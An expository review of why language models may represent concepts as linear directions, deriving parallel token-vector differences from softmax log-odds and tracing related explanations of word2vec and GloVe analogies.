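# Softmax log-odds and hidden-concept models as explanations of linear concept directions in language models

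## Language models, softmax and what "linear" means

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in a vector space. A concept might be the gender of a person in the text, the tense of a verb or the language of a sentence. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) write in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the idea is appealing because, if it is true, simple linear algebra can help people interpret and control a model. One family of explanations derives the directions from the models' training task, which is to predict the next piece of text. These explanations start from the last step of that prediction, the softmax function, which ties the probabilities of words to differences between vectors.

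### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text x, it assigns each token y in the vocabulary a probability p(y|x) of coming next. Most current models are transformers, neural networks whose stacked layers all work on vectors of the same length d.

The computation begins by replacing each token of the text with a learned vector of d numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each text position to which every layer adds its output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two additions per layer. An attention block computes weighted sums over the vectors at the current and earlier positions, so that the vector at "bank" can come to depend on an earlier "river".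 A feed-forward block then treats each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole layer as one sum, where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

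Some newer designs use several parallel streams instead of one. The models tested in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), for example, had four.

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the d numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Many models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction and takes less computation. The result at the last text position is the context vector, λ(x). The next-token probabilities depend on the text only through these d numbers.

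The model also stores an output vector for every token, the token vector γ(y). (Many papers call λ(x) the embedding and γ(y) the unembedding.) *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) notes that some models reuse their input vectors as output vectors. For a sense of scale, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the open model Qwen 3 8B with 36 layers, d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. That model keeps separate input and output vectors, while Qwen 3 models with 4 billion parameters or fewer use one set for both.

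The score of a token, its logit, is the inner product λ(x)·γ(y): multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum of these terms over the whole vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### The log-odds identity

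The log-odds of two tokens after the same text x is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, log[p(y₁|x)/p(y₀|x)]. A value of 0 means the tokens are equally likely. A value of 1.1 means y₁ is about three times as likely as y₀, and −1.1 means the reverse.

Write Z(x) for the sum in the softmax's denominator. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

p(y₁|x)/p(y₀|x) = [exp(λ(x)·γ(y₁))/Z(x)] / [exp(λ(x)·γ(y₀))/Z(x)]

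Z(x) depends on the text but not on the token under consideration, so the same number divides the top and the bottom and cancels. Taking the logarithm removes the exponentials and leaves

log p(y₁|x)/p(y₀|x) = λ(x)·γ(y₁) − λ(x)·γ(y₀) = λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

For example, let d = 2, λ(x) = (2, 1), γ("queen") = (1, 0.5) and γ("king") = (0.5, 1). The logits are 2.5 and 2, so the log-odds is 0.5 and "queen" is about 1.65 times as likely as "king". The difference of the token vectors is (0.5, −0.5), and its inner product with λ(x) is also 0.5. The scores of the other tokens in the vocabulary don't affect this ratio.

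The probability of a single token depends on the context vector in a complicated way, because Z(x) involves every token in the vocabulary. The log-odds of a pair of tokens is a linear function of the context vector, with the same coefficient vector, γ(y₁) − γ(y₀), for every text. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds even for an untrained model with random vectors. It gives each pair of tokens a direction, but it does not imply that the direction for "king" and "queen" is related to the direction for "man" and "woman". Any explanation of concept directions needs a further premise about language or training to relate the directions of different pairs.

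Real models vary the last step in small ways, most of them harmless. Some add a fixed bias to each token's logit, which shifts the log-odds of a pair by a constant. Users often sample text at a "temperature" τ, which divides all logits by τ before the softmax (*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, 2026). This also divides the log-odds by τ but leaves the direction unchanged. The final normalisation matters more when working with the residual stream just before it. RMSNorm divides that vector by a number that varies from text to text, so the log-odds of a pair is linear in the vector only up to this factor.

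Google's Gemma 2 is an exception. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the model replaces each final logit o with 30·tanh(o/30), which caps it between −30 and 30. Small logits hardly change, but logits of 40 and 20 become about 26.1 and 17.5, so the log-odds between them falls from 20 to about 8.6. The log-odds is then the difference between two tanh terms and no longer an inner product. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tested one prediction that relies on a linear approximation of the output step. The prediction was off by 2.1 to 5.6% in models without a cap and by a median of 28% in Gemma 2, and the cap accounts for most of that gap.

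### Concepts and counterfactual pairs

To connect the identity with concepts, Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. For example, an output can change from English to French and keep its meaning, or from describing a man to describing a woman and keep its language. Formally, a concept is a latent (unobserved) variable W that the context influences and that in turn influences the output. Park and colleagues consider only concepts with two values and fix an order, such as male⇒female, so that the sign of a vector has a meaning. They also assume that the output token determines the concept's value; for example, "king" implies male.

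A counterfactual pair is two tokens or two texts that differ in only one concept. "King" and "queen" are such a pair for gender, and "king" and "roi" are one for English⇒French. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Gender and English⇒French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, since no word can be switched to both French and Russian at once.

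The definition is about text and places no requirements on the model's internals. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch says that concepts are things people can articulate and need no special status for the model.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Researchers who call a concept linear may mean that the vector differences of its counterfactual pairs share a direction. For token vectors, this requires γ("queen") − γ("king") to be parallel to γ("woman") − γ("man"), and likewise for every other pair. The differences may vary in length, but each must be a positive multiple of one common vector, the concept direction. The same requirement can be applied to context vectors, using pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England".

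"Linear" may instead mean that a linear probe can predict the concept from the model's internal vectors. A probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples, such as texts marked by whether their continuation is in English or French. Training fits a vector w and a number b so that w·λ(x) + b approximates the log-odds of French. This procedure doesn't use counterfactual pairs.

"Linear" may also mean that a steering vector changes the target concept in the output without changing other concepts. Park and colleagues give an example from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. After "Long live the", the model's most probable next word is "king". As they added more of a male⇒female vector to the context vector, "queen" became the most probable next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

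As Veitch says in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, nothing obvious links these properties. Park and colleagues do prove links between them under certain conditions. But the properties could give different vectors for the same concept. If French texts in the training data were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could improve its accuracy by picking up traces of French. Its vector w would then mix the two concepts, whereas the difference between "king" and "queen" would not.

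A probe and a steering vector for the same concept can also point in different directions when both work perfectly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives an example with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose that a model marks "cat" by adding (1, 0) and "happy" by adding (1, 1). A probe for "cat" must give 1 on the cat vector and 0 on the happy vector, so it must be (1, −1), which differs from both feature vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) generalizes this. If all internal vectors are rewritten in new coordinates by multiplying them by an invertible matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. Probes and steering vectors are therefore different kinds of mathematical object, although computers store both as lists of d numbers.

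"Linear" has a further sense in work on superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. There it means that an internal vector is a weighted sum of feature vectors, only a few of which are active at a time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a formalisation of this kind. Such sums do not guarantee that a linear probe can read the features. Garg and colleagues show that if at most k features are active at once, linear probes need a dimension that grows roughly as k², while nonlinear methods can recover the same features from a dimension proportional to k, ignoring logarithmic factors. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the company's earlier definition had conflated the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features add and scale as vectors do. The second claim does not imply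 the first, because a feature that adds and scales in this way can still occupy a plane.

### A phrase in loose use

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted the papers on Google Scholar that use the term. They found five up to the end of 2022, the earliest a 1976 psychology paper about how people picture numbers along a line. Another 11 appeared in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The survey also sorts a selection of papers by how they use the hypothesis. Nearly forty assume it to justify a method such as probing or steering, and four offer theoretical analyses that support it. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) is typical of the larger group and bases its explanation of why steering works on the hypothesis.

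Much of this literature does not say how many concepts the claim covers. If it means that all features a network uses are linear directions, counterexamples have already refuted it. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weaker claim that some features are linear directions, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question is not one of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data.

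Their examples support this. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the problems on one word-analogy test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. Probes on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy on the same network reached 99% when the researchers redefined the feature as whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent.

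Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A successful probe shows that the representation encodes the information linearly, but it takes an intervention to show that later computation uses that information. A derivation from the softmax bears more directly on use, since the log-odds identity describes how the model turns λ(x) into output probabilities.

The identity leaves open whether the prediction task forces counterfactual pairs to share a direction or merely permits it, and where in the network any such forcing would occur. The formula contains only λ(x) and γ(y), so its direct consequences concern the last layer, but experiments often find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. In one 28-layer model that Lee and colleagues cite, probes and steering vectors for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15.

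## From fixed log-odds to parallel directions

The premise that links the directions of different token pairs is that their log-odds stay in a fixed positive proportion in every context. For example, any text that favours "queen" over "king" must also favour "woman" over "man". Under this premise, the differences between the token vectors in each pair must be parallel. Earlier work on word vectors used the same reasoning.

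### The argument step by step

Take two pairs of tokens and write Δa and Δb for the differences of their token vectors, for example:

Δa = γ("queen") − γ("king")

Δb = γ("woman") − γ("man")

By the log-odds identity, the log-odds of the first pair after a text x is λ(x)·Δa, and that of the second pair is λ(x)·Δb. Now suppose that a single number β relates the two in every context:

λ(x)·Δa = β λ(x)·Δb for every x

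If β is 1, the two log-odds are always equal. If β is 2, the first is always twice the second. The log-odds themselves can vary freely from text to text, as long as β does not. Moving everything to one side gives

λ(x)·(Δa − βΔb) = 0 for every x

The vector Δa − βΔb has an inner product of zero with every context vector, so it is at right angles to all of them and to every weighted sum of them. If the context vectors span the whole d-dimensional space, one of those sums is Δa − βΔb itself. Only the zero vector is at right angles to itself, so Δa = βΔb and the two differences are parallel.

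The converse is easier to prove. If Δa = βΔb, taking the inner product of both sides with λ(x) gives proportional log-odds in every context. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves both implications as a single lemma. It excludes β = 0 because otherwise a pair with identical token vectors would count as parallel to every other pair, while no other pair would count as parallel to it. For two pairs to share a concept direction, β must also be positive. A negative β means the pairs point in opposite directions, for instance because one pair lists "woman" before "man".

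The conclusion is weaker if the context vectors do not span the space. Suppose d = 3 and every context vector has 0 as its third coordinate. Then Δa = (1, 2, 5) and Δb = (1, 2, −4) give the same log-odds in every context, although they are not parallel. Their third coordinates have no effect on any probability, so the probabilities cannot constrain them. The lemma of Marconato and colleagues covers this case too, because it requires the differences to be parallel only within a subspace N, which leaves out the components that never affect the output.

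Similarly, nearly proportional log-odds do not guarantee nearly parallel differences, because context vectors may vary only slightly in some direction. For example, if the third coordinate never exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, the two differences above give log-odds within 0.09 of each other.

The proof needs only d texts whose context vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, rather than every context. For Qwen 3 8B, d is 4,096. If the log-odds of two pairs are exactly proportional in those texts, the softmax makes them proportional in all other texts.

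### Steering without a shared direction

A simpler fact about softmax models resembles this result but says much less. Add a fixed vector v to the context vector, and the log-odds of any pair with difference Δ becomes

(λ(x) + v)·Δ = λ(x)·Δ + v·Δ

The shift, v·Δ, is the same for every text. This is true for any vector v and any pair of tokens, even in an untrained model with random vectors. So if a steering vector shifts the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by the same amount in thousands of texts, that is not evidence about how the model represents gender.

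Equal shifts across several pairs are not strong evidence either. Finding a vector v that raises the female log-odds by exactly 1 in each of 50 gender pairs means solving 50 linear equations in d unknowns. A solution exists whenever the 50 differences are linearly independent, as random vectors in 4,096 dimensions almost certainly are. Such a vector exists even in an untrained model, but there it would have no systematic effect on a fifty-first pair. But if the pairs share a direction, a vector found from a few of them will also raise the female log-odds in new pairs.

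The substantive claim is that the differences of many pairs are parallel, which would practically never be true of random vectors. In the log-odds account, this regularity comes from the text that the model learned to predict. The lemma itself doesn't involve meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that it would apply equally to random strings such as "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" if their probabilities happened to have the right symmetry. They suggest that the symmetries found for meaningful words reflect regularities in what people write. Since parallel differences and proportional log-odds are equivalent, neither can explain the other without some further reason. The explanation therefore depends on why text would have proportional log-odds and whether models learn them.

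### The condition for two yes-or-no concepts

For two concepts with two values each, the condition takes an exact form. Let a be 1 for royalty and 0 for commoners, and let b be 1 for female and 0 for male. The pair (a, b) then picks out one of four tokens: "man" (0, 0), "woman" (0, 1), "king" (1, 0) or "queen" (1, 1). Dai, Ding and Wahba (2012), in *Multivariate Bernoulli distribution*, write the log-probability of two such variables as a sum of four terms. *Estimating Conditional Covariance between labels for Multilabel Data* (2025) uses the same formula and lets the coefficients depend on an input x. With a text as the input, the formula is

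log p(a, b|x) = θ0 + θa·a + θb·b + θab·ab

where each θ may take a different value for each text. The formula assumes nothing about language, since four coefficients can reproduce any four nonzero probabilities. Other tokens in the vocabulary affect only θ0.

Setting a and b to 0 or 1 shows what the coefficients mean:

- The log-odds of "woman" against "man" is θb.
- The log-odds of "queen" against "king" is θb + θab.
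- The log-odds of "king" against "man" is θa.
- The log-odds of "queen" against "woman" is θa + θab.

The last coefficient, θab, is the interaction. It is the part of the log-probability that no sum of a royalty term and a gender term can express. In terms of the four probabilities,

θab = log [p(1,1|x) p(0,0|x) / (p(1,0|x) p(0,1|x))]

The gender log-odds are equal for royals and commoners only if θab = 0. If this holds in every context, any change of text shifts the log-odds of both gender pairs by the same amount. Parallel differences require a weaker condition. For gender, it is θb + θab = βθb with the same β in every context, so θab must be a fixed multiple of θb. For royalty, θab must likewise be a fixed multiple of θa.

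Dai and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Here, independence within each context means that a reader who knows the text, and knows that one of the four tokens comes next, learns nothing about royalty from the gender. The concepts can still be correlated across a whole body of text, for example if texts about royalty are mostly about women.

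Some contexts have an interaction. In a text about beekeeping, "queen" is far more likely than "king", but "woman" need not be more likely than "man". A biography of Elizabeth II could have a similar effect after the words "the reigning".

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) apply a version of the zero-interaction condition to a whole vocabulary. They call a next-token distribution "concept-factorizable" if the odds of the concept are the same in every counterfactual pair. After "He is my", the odds of "mother" against "father" would have to equal those of "aunt" against "uncle", while neutral tokens such as "friend" could have any probability. They note that real distributions may not satisfy this condition.

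### From zero interaction to a parallelogram

The softmax turns the condition on probabilities into a condition on vectors. Write γ₁₁ for the token vector of "queen", γ₁₀ for "king", γ₀₁ for "woman" and γ₀₀ for "man". Each log-probability is λ(x)·γ minus log Z(x). The interaction adds two of these log-probabilities and subtracts the other two, so log Z(x) cancels and

θab = λ(x)·(γ₁₁ − γ₁₀ − γ₀₁ + γ₀₀)

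If the interaction is zero in every context and the context vectors span the space, the vector in brackets must be zero:

γ₁₁ − γ₁₀ − γ₀₁ + γ₀₀ = 0

Rearranging gives γ₁₁ − γ₁₀ = γ₀₁ − γ₀₀. The step from "king" to "queen" then has the same direction and length as the step from "man" to "woman", so the four token vectors form the corners of a parallelogram.

If θab is instead a nonzero multiple of θb, the two gender sides are parallel but have different lengths. The four tokens then form a trapezoid, unless they all lie on one line. The two royalty sides of the trapezoid are not parallel, so only gender has a concept direction. Two concepts with different directions can both be linear only if the tokens form a parallelogram, which means the interaction is zero. There is therefore freedom to choose β when only one concept must have a direction, but not when both must.

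### A worked example with four tokens

For example, suppose a model has d = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and each token's vector equals its concept values, so that γ("man") = (0, 0), γ("woman") = (0, 1), γ("king") = (1, 0) and γ("queen") = (1, 1). These vectors are the corners of a square, which is a parallelogram.

Suppose the context vector after some text is λ = (0.5, 1.2). The logits are 0 for "man", 1.2 for "woman", 0.5 for "king" and 1.7 for "queen". The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.09, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.48. The log-odds of "woman" against "man" is 1.2, and so is the log-odds of "queen" against "king". The log-odds of "king" against "man" and of "queen" against "woman" are both 0.5.

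Adding the gender direction, (0, 1), to the context vector gives (0.5, 2.2). The probabilities change to about 0.04, 0.34, 0.06 and 0.56. Both gender log-odds rise from 1.2 to 2.2, and both royalty log-odds stay at 0.5. The combined probability of the two female tokens rises from 0.77 to 0.90, while that of the two royal tokens stays at 0.62.

If "queen" moves to (1.4, 1) and the other tokens stay where they are, the difference between "queen" and "king" becomes (0.4, 1), which is not parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man", (0, 1). If the context vector is (λ₁, λ₂), the log-odds of "queen" against "king" is now 0.4λ₁ + λ₂, which depends on the royalty coordinate λ₁, whereas the log-odds of "woman" against "man" is still λ₂.

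| Context vector | "woman" against "man" | "queen" against "king", with "queen" at (1, 1) | "queen" against "king", with "queen" at (1.4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.2) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| (0.5, 2.2) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| (2, 1.2) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| (−1, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

No single β relates the second column to the last. In the bottom row, the two even have opposite signs, because the model gives "woman" a higher probability than "man" but "king" a higher probability than "queen".

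The first two rows also show that a steering test can miss the loss of the shared gender direction. After the move has destroyed that direction, adding (0, 1) still raises the gender log-odds of both pairs by exactly 1. The loss appears only when the royalty coordinate changes. Raising λ₁ from 0.5 to 2 leaves the log-odds of "woman" against "man" at 1.2 but raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" from 1.4 to 2.0.

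Royalty still has a direction after the move. The difference between "king" and "man" is (1, 0), and the difference between "queen" and "woman" is (1.4, 0), so the four tokens form a trapezoid. The interaction is 0.4λ₁, which is always 0.4 times θa, so the condition for parallel royalty differences holds with β = 1.4.

### More concepts and weaker conditions

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of concepts. The general formula of Dai and colleagues has a coefficient for every pair of variables, every group of three and so on, so three yes-or-no concepts have four possible interactions and ten have 1,013. For gender to have the same log-odds in every counterfactual pair, only the interactions that involve gender must be zero. Royalty and grammatical number, for example, may interact with each other. With ten concepts, 511 of the interactions involve gender.

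In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) prove a version of the parallelogram result for any number of concepts with any number of values. They study CLIP, a model that uses a softmax to match images with captions. The image corresponds to the context and the caption to the next token. If the image vectors span the space, each caption vector is a sum of vectors, one for each of the caption's concept values, exactly when the concepts are independent given any image. They write that much of the analysis also applies to language models.

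Such sums take up very few dimensions. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, but if the vectors for those combinations are additive, they span at most 11 dimensions. Vectors placed without any regularity would span more. In real models, the additive form can be useful even when it holds only approximately. On MIT-States, a dataset of images labelled with an attribute and an object, Trager and colleagues replaced 28,175 caption vectors with sums built from 360 vectors. CLIP's accuracy at naming both labels rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, the same method lowered it from 12.4% to 10.8%. Sums work poorly for some combinations, such as "green house", where "green" has a different meaning than it has with most other objects.

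Trager and colleagues also consider a weaker condition than exact independence, which compares only rankings. For the four tokens above, any text that makes "woman" more likely than "man" must also make "queen" more likely than "king", by whatever amount, and any text that makes "king" more likely than "man" must also make "queen" more likely than "woman". If this holds for context vectors in every direction, the four token vectors must again form a parallelogram, unless they all lie on one line. This is because when two differences between token vectors point in different directions, there is always some context vector for which they give opposite signs, as in the bottom row of the table.

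This condition is weaker in each context but requires many more contexts. Exact proportionality in d suitable contexts is enough to show that the vectors are parallel. A finite set of rankings always allows some deviation from parallel, though the possible deviation shrinks as the contexts become more varied.

### What the argument assumes

Proportional log-odds and parallel differences are exactly equivalent for a model's own probabilities. Using this equivalence to explain concept directions by the structure of text also requires assuming that the model has learned the log-odds found in text.

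Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why a model may fail to match them exactly. A fixed dimension d limits which distributions the model can express. The softmax also gives every token a probability above zero, although some continuations never occur in real text. If "king" never follows "She is the", the true log-odds of "queen" against "king" is infinite, and no finite context vector can reproduce it. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) prove a related theorem in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. It avoids this problem by using only contexts that leave the concept open, though they call its requirement of matching log-odds stringent.

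Unlikely tokens are another source of error. After "The capital of France is", both "king" and "queen" might have a probability of one in a million. Doubling one of these probabilities would change their log-odds by 0.69 but would hardly affect how well the model predicts text. Training therefore does little to constrain the log-odds of a pair in contexts where both tokens are unlikely, yet the argument treats all contexts alike.

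The contexts must also be varied enough for their vectors to span the space. Marconato and colleagues' diversity condition requires this and also requires the differences of token vectors to span the space, but the argument for parallel differences uses only the first requirement. If the proportionality holds only for some texts, such as those that leave gender open, the vectors of those texts must span the space. Otherwise, the differences are guaranteed to be parallel only within the smaller space that those vectors span.

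Finally, the argument applies only to concepts that single tokens can express. If a model splits a word into several tokens, the word's probability is a product of several softmax outputs, each with its own context vector. The denominators Z(x) no longer cancel in the ratio of two such words' probabilities, so the log-odds is not a linear function of any one context vector.

Many concepts have no suitable pairs of tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example, since no specific pair of tokens marks the difference between a true statement and a false one. Lee and colleagues make the same objection with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The bridge has no natural opposite to complete a counterfactual pair.

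## The same argument for word vectors

Explanations of this form predate large language models by several years. They were first developed for word vectors, which a model stores in a table with one fixed entry for each word. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, the best-known method for learning such a table. They found that they could complete analogies by adding and subtracting the vectors. The vector nearest to "king" − "man" + "woman" is often that of "queen", so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. This surprised researchers because word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other, not from analogies.

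### Co-occurrence and vector differences

Two words co-occur when they appear within a few words of each other. Let p(w, c) be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring words is w and c, and let p(w) and p(c) be the frequencies of the two words. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))]

A value of 0 means the words co-occur as often as they would by chance, and a positive value means they co-occur more often.

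Word2vec gives each word two vectors: u(w) for its appearances at the centre of a window of text, and v(c) for its appearances as a neighbour. Suppose that u(w)·v(c) equals PMI(w, c) for every pair of words. Since p(w, c) = p(w) p(c|w), the PMI is also log p(c|w) − log p(c). Subtracting the PMI of one word from that of another removes log p(c), which leaves

(u("queen") − u("king"))·v(c) = log [p(c|"queen") / p(c|"king")]

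The difference between two word vectors therefore fixes a ratio for every possible neighbour. For "queen" and "king", the ratio is high for "she", low for "he" and close to 1 for "throne". If "woman" and "man" have the same ratio as "queen" and "king" for every neighbour, and the neighbour vectors span the space, then the two differences are equal by the proof for fixed log-odds.

By Bayes' rule, the same inner product equals the log-odds of "queen" against "king" given the neighbour c, minus a constant that depends on how common the two words are overall. This is the log-odds identity with a single neighbouring word as the context.

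### Do trained vectors match PMI?

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. The ratios for "water" and "fashion", which don't distinguish ice from steam, were 1.36 and 0.96. Pennington and colleagues looked for a function that would produce such ratios from word vectors. They required its only input to be the inner product of the neighbouring word's vector with the difference between the vectors of the two words being compared. They also required it to turn sums into products. The exponential function does this, so inner products must match logarithms of co-occurrence probabilities. GloVe fits them to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, with an adjustable constant for each word.

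This derivation assumes linearity when it requires the function to depend only on vector differences. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) make this objection in *RAND-WALK* and add that the fit is too loose to guarantee accurate analogies.

Word2vec's training also leads to PMI, although linearity was not a design goal. For each real pair of neighbours, its most common version draws k random words as fake neighbours. The model then estimates the probability that a pair is real, with u(w)·v(c) as the log-odds. The best value for each pair is the logarithm of the ratio of its real count to its expected fake count. Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that this value equals PMI(w, c) − log k. Since log k is the same for all pairs, subtracting one word vector from another cancels it.

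The proof assumes that each inner product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires vectors with very many dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's experiments had 189,533 words and at most 1,000 dimensions. With so few dimensions, the vectors can only approximate the PMI table, and the result depends on which errors the training method penalizes least.

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) compared 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words from Wikipedia. Word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies, while the vectors that best fit the PMI table by least squares solved only 8.4%. PMI falls towards minus infinity for word pairs that almost never co-occur, so a least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on those pairs.

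Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's training objective with an approximation they could solve exactly. If r is the ratio p(w, c)/(p(w) p(c)), the solution fits 2(r − 1)/(r + 1) rather than log r, which is the PMI. The two are nearly equal when r is close to 1, but 2(r − 1)/(r + 1) never falls below −2. Vectors fitted directly to it solved 66.3% of the analogies. PMI is therefore a useful idealisation of what word2vec learns, but an exact match to PMI cannot be the reason its analogies work.

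### A hidden topic that drifts

Arora and colleagues explain both why low-dimensional vectors would approximate PMI and why the errors do not ruin the analogies. In their model of text, a hidden topic vector t of length 1 drifts slowly in random directions. At each step, the model produces a word w with probability proportional to exp(t·u(w)). This is the softmax with t in place of λ(x), and each word has only one vector, u(w).

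Neighbouring words come from almost the same topic, so p(w, w′) is the average of exp(t·(u(w) + u(w′)))/Z² over all topics, where Z is the denominator of the softmax. If all directions of t are equally likely, the inner product of t with a fixed vector a roughly follows a bell curve with variance |a|²/d. The average of its exponential is then exp(|a|²/2d). Treating Z as the same for every topic gives

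log p(w, w′) ≈ |u(w) + u(w′)|²/2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) ≈ |u(w)|²/2d − log Z

Subtracting the logarithms of the two single-word probabilities from the first line leaves PMI(w, w′) ≈ u(w)·u(w′)/d.

Z is nearly constant if the word vectors are isotropic, meaning spread evenly over all directions. Arora and colleagues tested this on vectors for 68,430 words from Wikipedia. For 1,000 random topics, Z mostly stayed within 10% of its mean. The model also predicts that frequent words have longer vectors, and the squared lengths correlated at 0.75 with the logarithms of the word frequencies.

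The average error in the PMI formula was still 17%, and an analogy involves six inner products. But the difference between two word vectors has only d coordinates, and each word in the vocabulary gives one noisy equation for them. With n words, the errors largely average out, and the relative error is multiplied by about √(d/n), or roughly 1/15 for 300 dimensions and 68,430 words. This also explains why low-dimensional vectors do better on analogies than high-dimensional ones.

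Other work casts doubt on isotropy. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that word2vec's word vectors occupy a narrow cone and that its neighbour vectors point the opposite way. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, object to using a single vector per word because it would require PMI tables to be positive semi-definite, and those of typical corpora are not.

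The model also does not explain the central premise, that "king" and "queen" have roughly the same neighbour ratios as "man" and "woman". Arora and colleagues assume this and show that noise does not hide the resulting direction. Their topic vector can point anywhere and has no built-in coordinate for gender or royalty.

### Paraphrases and side lengths

Another group of explanations starts from relations between the words of an analogy. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, used paraphrase to explain why adding word vectors can give the vector of another word. Allen and Hospedales pointed out that this account assumes all words are equally frequent, whereas real frequencies are extremely uneven. They developed a version without that assumption.

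In their version, "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" if the words found near "king" have the same probabilities as the words found where "man" and "royal" appear together. For every neighbour c,

PMI("king", c) = PMI("man", c) + PMI("royal", c) + ρ(c) + σ(c) − τ

Here ρ(c) measures how far "king" is from a perfect paraphrase of "man" and "royal" together. σ(c) measures how strongly "man" and "royal" depend on each other near c, and τ measures their dependence overall. If the last three terms are small, moving from "man" to "king" adds the vector of "royal". If "queen" similarly paraphrases "woman" and "royal", the same step leads from "woman" to "queen", and the four word vectors form a parallelogram.

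The equation holds for any three words, even unrelated ones, because the last three terms account for any remaining difference. It explains analogies only if these terms are small or cancel between the two pairs. Allen and Hospedales also assume, without proving it for word2vec, that sums are preserved under compression to d dimensions. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) disputes this explanation.

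*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) states a condition on the four words directly. It defines the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y). This value must be the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", and the same for "king" and "man" as for "queen" and "woman". These equalities make opposite sides of the four-word figure equally long. The four word vectors must also lie in one plane, because a figure with equal opposite sides is a parallelogram only if it is flat.

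Allen and Hospedales object that this quantity lacks motivation. It also depends on how often "king" and "queen" co-occur, which seems to matter little for the analogy. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen" and retrained the vectors. The analogies still worked, although log p("king", "queen") was no longer finite. An explanation therefore has to draw on the words' relations to the rest of the vocabulary.

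### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) offer such an explanation in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They describe each word by n attributes, such as female or male and royal or common, each with a value of +1 or −1. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest case, where both values are equally common, attribute k multiplies the chance that two words co-occur by 1 + s_k if they share its value and by 1 − s_k if they do not. The strength s_k lies between 0 and 1.

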